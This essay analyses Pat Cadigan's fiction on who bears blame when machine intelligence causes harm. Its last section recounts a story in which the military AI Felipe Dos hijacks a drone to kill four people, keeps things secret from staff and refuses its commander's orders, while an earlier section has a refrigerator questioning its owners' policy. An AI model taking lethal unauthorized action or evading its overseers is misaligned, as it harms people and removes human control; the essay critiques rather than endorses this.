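Cadigan returned to virtual experience in *Tea from an Empty Cup* and *Dervish Is Digital*, where customers pay for the time they spend in a shared artificial reality. They wear suits and headsets and need no surgery. In the first book, Konstantin investigates the death of a young man who has the same fatal wound as the character he was playing. Wiggins (2005), in *Posthumanist Artificer*, takes the novel as evidence that nobody can immerse themselves fully in cyberspace, and connects its ghostly, disembodied figures with the alienated worker of the information age. In the second book, a woman complains that her former husband is stalking her in digital form. Visitors to artificial reality wear faces and bodies that somebody has designed, so a question about identity can also be a question about copyright. Gabe had the same problem with Marly and Caritha, but here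 it extends to the customers' own appearance.

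## Who is to blame when machine intelligence does harm

Gabe feared for his job because someone else owned the images behind Marly and Caritha. Art Fish, the self-aware program in *Synners*, has no owner, so it is not obvious who should answer for what it does. Blame for a machine's actions depends on who made it, who controls it, what harm follows and whose decision caused it. Cadigan answers these questions very differently in *Synners* and in two later stories, one about a refrigerator and one about a military AI.

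### Art Fish

Fez, an older hacker and a father figure to Sam and her friends, explains where Art came from in a passage quoted at length in *Synners: A.I.*, an undated commentary on the website Cyberartsweb. He supposes it began when everything on the network was consolidated into one commodity, the dataline. Nothing might have come of that if other people had not then added viruses, message boards that popped up wherever there was room, and programs that hackers squeezed into "the virtual spaces between bits", and then into the spaces between those.

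Accounts of the last step differ. According to Meyers, Art came about by accident when an artificial intelligence ran into a vaccine against computer viruses, while *Resilient Cyborgs* credits the hackers, who fed information into the network until a virus became self-aware. Nobody set out to build a mind in either version. In the Cyberartsweb commentary, SC suspects that complexity theorists would not think much of the idea, and points out that Robert Heinlein had already used it in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. If Fez is right, commercial concentration helped produce Art, but only by accident, and the hackers contributed at least as much.

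Art is clever, childish and vain. Sam thinks it typical that the first real AI "postured". Art runs the St. Dismas Infirmary for the Incurably Informed, a hidden exchange where hackers share what they have found, and warns drive-through customers about caffeine. *Resilient Cyborgs* observes that hardly anyone else in the novel seems concerned about other people's well-being. Art lives without permission in a network that others own, but it does them no harm.

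### The stroke and the spike

The harm starts in a human brain. Once Mark has his sockets, he connects more and more often, stays longer each time and loses all awareness of his body. He has a minor stroke while online. According to Vint (2000), in *Problematic Selves and Unexpected Others*, the stroke seems to pass through the network to other people with sockets, and the hackers learn that sockets may cause strokes. A major stroke then kills Mark's body, but his mind survives as data in the network, which is more or less what he wanted.

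The stroke also gets into the network, where it becomes the spike, a destructive pattern that grows as it travels and brings down communications worldwide. When it reaches someone connected through sockets, it finds "sensitive spots" in the brain and causes another stroke. Meyers adds that some victims kill themselves. Gina and Gabe survive because they happen to be offline.

Art observes that for the first time people can "die of bad memes". Wilbur replies that people have been dying of bad memes for some time, giving race, gender, sexuality and capital as examples. He says the sockets only cut out the "cultural middleman". This neatly brings capitalism back into the story, but it stretches the word "meme" a long way, because the people in the novel die from a signal that damages their brains, whatever they believe.

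The SF Encyclopedia's phrase about viruses that pass for AIs fits the spike better than it fits Art. Cadigan gives the spike at most a trace of consciousness and calls it "no more deliberately evil than cobra venom". It has no plan and cannot weigh one action against another. The spike is hard to treat as a case of AI acting alone because it is a middle-aged man's illness that spreads through a worldwide network.

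Diversifications would be much more to blame if it had known about the strokes before it put sockets on sale, but neither Vint nor *Resilient Cyborgs* accuses it of that. Vint credits the discovery to the hackers, and *Resilient Cyborgs* describes the strokes as unexpected. Other people already had sockets when Mark's first stroke began to spread. It was too late to prevent the launch, but a company that was watching its customers could perhaps still have stopped selling sockets.

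The case against Diversifications is therefore that it hastily sold the operation to the public after trying it on a handful of people, with Mark as its main test subject. *PLOT SUMMARY*, another page on the Cyberartsweb site, notes that Gina bitterly resents the company for using him as a guinea pig. She has a point, although Mark took part willingly.

If a university hospital had owned the sockets, Mark could still have had a stroke while connected, and the spike could still have crashed the network. But far fewer people would have died, because a hospital would have had little reason to sell brain surgery to healthy customers who wanted better rock videos. Diversifications did not cause the first stroke, but by selling sockets it exposed thousands of people to it. Society also got everything through the dataline, which made the crash more damaging.

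### How Gina and Gabe defeat it

Art survives by damping itself down until the spike no longer detects it. Sam's insulin pump, which she has modified to work as a small computer, is also safe because it has had no contact with the infected network. It runs on power from her body and uses a pair of glasses as its screen. Sam uses it to get into the dead system and wake Art, who finds Mark still alive there as data. The hackers reason that if a brain can fall ill online, it should be treatable there too.

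Art and Mark retreat into Sam's device for protection, and in that small space they merge into Markt, which Cadigan describes as "two aspects of one consciousness". With Markt's help, Gina and Gabe enter the network through their sockets. The spike confronts them with their worst memories and fears, and each has trouble telling the other person from a memory of that person. Gabe relives the punch Gina gave him when they first met, and while his real body lies on the floor of a room in the Mimosa, his face bruises again in the same place. Vint explains that they break out of the simulation, and so beat the spike, by touching each other's virtual bodies.

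Gina then lets Markt copy her mind and merge with the copy. One version of her stays with Mark and the other goes home, which neatly resolves her decades-long worry about abandoning him.

*PLOT SUMMARY* fairly calls the virus implausible and the ending a little too neat. Even with these flaws, the story shows an AI that nobody planned or owned helping to save the network, while a commercial product that people chose to install has exposed them to what kills them.

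### The argument over a ban

The porn channels are the first to come back on the dataline. The authorities need people with sockets to repair the network, so they force those who survived the spike to connect again. This compulsion comes from the state, not Diversifications, and it falls on the people with the most reason never to plug in again.

Nicoll describes the company in *Synners* as about to discover that "it is not immune to consequences", but the industry seems to largely escape them. Nobody appears to have asked whether the operation should have had safeguards before its first launch. Gina reports that nobody is performing it for now, though she expects sales to resume once "they get the safeguards done right".

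Gabe has moved to a remote ranch house with no network connection, where he makes videos for the local schools. When Sam and Gina track him down, he is shocked to learn that sockets are still legal. He thinks there should be only "appropriate technology". Gina answers that all appropriate technology hurt somebody, and her examples include nuclear fission, the Ford assembly line, the aeroplane and fire. "Every technology has its original sin", she tells him, which makes them all "original synners". She adds that they still have to live with what they have made.

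The critic Laura Chernaik, whom *Resilient Cyborgs* quotes with approval, calls Gabe's argument for a ban "another Garden trope", comparing it to the wish to return to Eden. Gina's reply draws on the same Bible story, in which original sin prevents anyone from going back. The criticism fits Gabe's ranch house better than his proposal. A ban on one surgical procedure that has just killed a great many people would be ordinary medical regulation, and Gabe still makes videos for a living, so he has hardly renounced machines. Vint reads his retreat more kindly, as a warning that life online can weaken people's ties to those who live near them.

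Gina's speech makes it hard to call Cadigan a technophobe. Another character wants to forbid the new machine, and Cadigan gives the better lines to Gina, who answers him and who uses the machine herself and enjoys it. Vint concludes that *Synners* is "not anti-technological", and asks instead for attention to what technology does to people.

Gina's speech puts too little blame on Diversifications, though. Nobody owned fire or chose a date to launch it, as the company did with sockets. If every technology has its original sin, a company that skipped its safety checks has done nothing unusual, and Gina's "we" makes her as responsible for the sockets as Manny Rivera. She may well mean that, since she made videos with them, but the customers who died had made nothing. *Resilient Cyborgs* takes her side and finds hope in the way she and Sam turn exploitative technology to their own purposes. But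 this is a solution for hackers and artists, since most people who bought sockets couldn't have rebuilt an insulin pump as Sam does.

### A refrigerator with doubts

In "Business as Usual" (2014), first published in MIT Technology Review's anthology *Twelve Tomorrows*, Cadigan imagines a machine that understands what its owners are doing and objects. The narrator, Cara, designs the interfaces through which people talk to household appliances. Her grandmother, Nonna, used to believe her new insulin pump hated her. As far as anyone knew, the pump had no such feelings. But when Nonna ate some of the bread meant for the ducks, the pump reported it to the household computer, which made a note on the dinner menu.

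Cara works for LifeCandy, a firm that supplies services to many larger companies. Several major health insurers have jointly made a programme called Healthy Home compulsory for their customers, which locks their refrigerators once they have eaten enough. LifeCandy has to refit tens of thousands of homes quickly, and its own insurer has signed up, so Cara's refrigerator is also locked until six in the morning. She goes to a clinic because she can't stop thinking about the door. A doctor and three medical students tell her this is normal and that she needs to develop some willpower, though she points out that she had plenty before the lock.

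Refrigerators with problems telephone the designer on call. One of them, in a household with alarming cholesterol, has already asked Cara why its people seem to be trying to kill themselves. Now it calls at night to ask how locking a door teaches anyone to live more healthily, and "where is free will in all of this?" Cara assumes that a colleague is playing a joke, but the refrigerator has evidence. People are pulling the handle more often, and the likelihood of eating disorders and anxiety in the household has risen sharply. The toilet has also revealed that some residents are eating out and consuming more fat and sugar, although the amount of food at home has not gone down.

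Cara suggests that a refrigerator shouldn't worry about this sort of thing. The refrigerator replies that it belongs to a system meant to "nurture, protect, and assist" the people in the house, so their freedom is part of its job. Its argument is sound, and better than any reply the humans in the story give.

Cara's supervisor, Darae, first makes her take a drug test and then recites the insurers' trial results. Between 86 and 96 per cent of participants became healthier, 2 per cent did not change and 0.5 per cent got worse, a group that included people who fell seriously ill during the trial. Cara works out that if 86 per cent improved, 11.5 per cent of the participants are missing from the results, and that even if 96 per cent improved, 1.5 per cent are missing. She does not ask where those people went, because she is afraid of losing her job. Darae prefers to blame the customers, saying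 they would have no trouble if they stopped yanking on a door they knew was locked.

LifeCandy takes the cheapest option and alters the software so that refrigerators can no longer discuss free will, though they still care about it. They keep ringing Cara, now to complain that they can't say what is bothering them. She gets round the block by talking with them about people's capacity to exercise "free penguins".

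The refrigerator's concern, like Art, was unplanned and does no harm. Cara has never met a programmer, and nobody at LifeCandy seems to have wanted appliances with opinions. The insurers chose the lock, and LifeCandy chose to silence the complaint. The insurers also made it hard for customers to switch by acting together, so concentrated corporate power matters more here than in *Mindplayers* or *Fools*. But a government health service could impose the same lock and might have the same trouble with its statistics. Cara calls this a first-world problem, and people can get around the system with a picnic cooler. Her penguins let her and the refrigerators talk again, but the doors stay locked.

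### Felipe Dos chooses a target

Cadigan's *AI and the Trolley Problem* (Reactor, 2018) is set on a half-empty airbase in England, where the United States runs a secret research laboratory. No company is behind the AI, Felipe Dos, which operates most of the base, including four armed robots that the staff call donkeys. The commander, Gillian Wong, hopes the first truly intelligent machine will be developed by the free world, "but not by the private sector". She believes such a machine could spare young people from combat.

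Felipe has hijacked a drone from a training base in America, flown it fifty miles and blown up a ground control station in Utah, where a pilot was directing another drone on a real mission. Four people are dead and two are critically injured, one of whom will probably die. Felipe made no attempt to hide what it had done, but it has stopped speaking to everyone on the base. Wong sends Helen Matthias, the resident specialist in machine ethics, to find out why.

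Felipe agrees to talk to Helen if they walk outdoors and it can speak through one of the donkeys. It explains that the mission drone was on its way to support a raid on a terrorist hideout near other people, including children. It estimated a ninety per cent chance that at least a dozen noncombatants would be seriously injured or killed. It had tried and failed to take over the drone, and disabling it would only have led the authorities to send another, so Felipe attacked the people in charge. It cannot tell Helen how it reached its figures because her security clearance is too low.

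"In the end, it was the trolley problem", Felipe tells Helen, referring to the thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The comparison is poor. The drone was still miles from its target, so the deaths it threatened were less certain than those of the five people on the track. The pilot in Utah was also steering the weapon, so Felipe did something closer to shooting the driver than to killing an innocent bystander. When Helen argues that the terrorists will now go on to kill many more people, Felipe answers that this isn't certain. But Felipe also acted without certainty, since its own estimate left a one in ten chance that it was wrong.

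Some of Helen's own arguments don't hold up. She tells Felipe it must not kill "people on our side", then tries to say what they are fighting for and rejects several answers as lame. Felipe asks whether the soldiers waiting near the hideout were going to shoot other human beings. She has no good reply and promises to bring in people who can explain it better.

The base had given Felipe full access to the internet, though nobody had programmed it to break into other systems. Felipe had also been deciding for itself what to tell people. It had switched off the bathroom surveillance equipment without telling Helen, a seemingly considerate act, but she sees that an AI able to keep that secret could also keep an attack secret. Wong is officially Felipe's commander, but Felipe has refused to speak to her and will not treat Helen's order to stop killing people as binding until Wong confirms it.

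Felipe also wants an apology. That morning Cora Jordan, a staff member who had stopped taking her bipolar medication, rode one of the donkeys like a horse, and Felipe believes this has damaged its credibility. It asks who should have known that Cora was off her medication. Helen answers that Cora was legally competent and is responsible for her own behaviour. Felipe accepts this, although it suspects the reasoning is faulty.

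When Wong asks whether they have a killer AI, Helen replies, "Not at the moment." If they ever do, she says, "we'll have only ourselves to blame". She has just held Cora responsible for a prank, even though Cora was unwell, yet she blames Felipe's builders for an attack that Felipe planned and can defend at length. There is a case for blaming the builders, since Felipe may not be the sort of thing that can deserve blame, and Helen privately thinks her colleagues don't understand what they are doing. But their ignorance does not show that anyone other than Felipe decided to kill those four people.

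Commenting on Reactor, the reader Gerry Quinn objected that the base does, functionally, have a killer AI, or at least one that "kills the wrong people". Another reader, Patrick Mares, found it terrifying that an AI would kill to defend its own idea of humanity's best interest, and thought readers were meant to take the AI's side. Both are reasonable responses to Helen's verdict. Nobody ordered the strike or stood to profit from it, and a company that gave Felipe the same access could have had the same result, so a change of owner would not remove the danger.

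The humans in control are also partly to blame. The military had armed the drones and accepted the risk to the civilians whom Felipe says it was protecting. The refrigerator had much the same complaint about its owners' policy, but could act on it only by telephone. Helen now advises Wong to write the apology, and the story ends before Wong has confirmed the order against further killing. Even if she confirms it, the order protects only people affiliated with "us or our allies".
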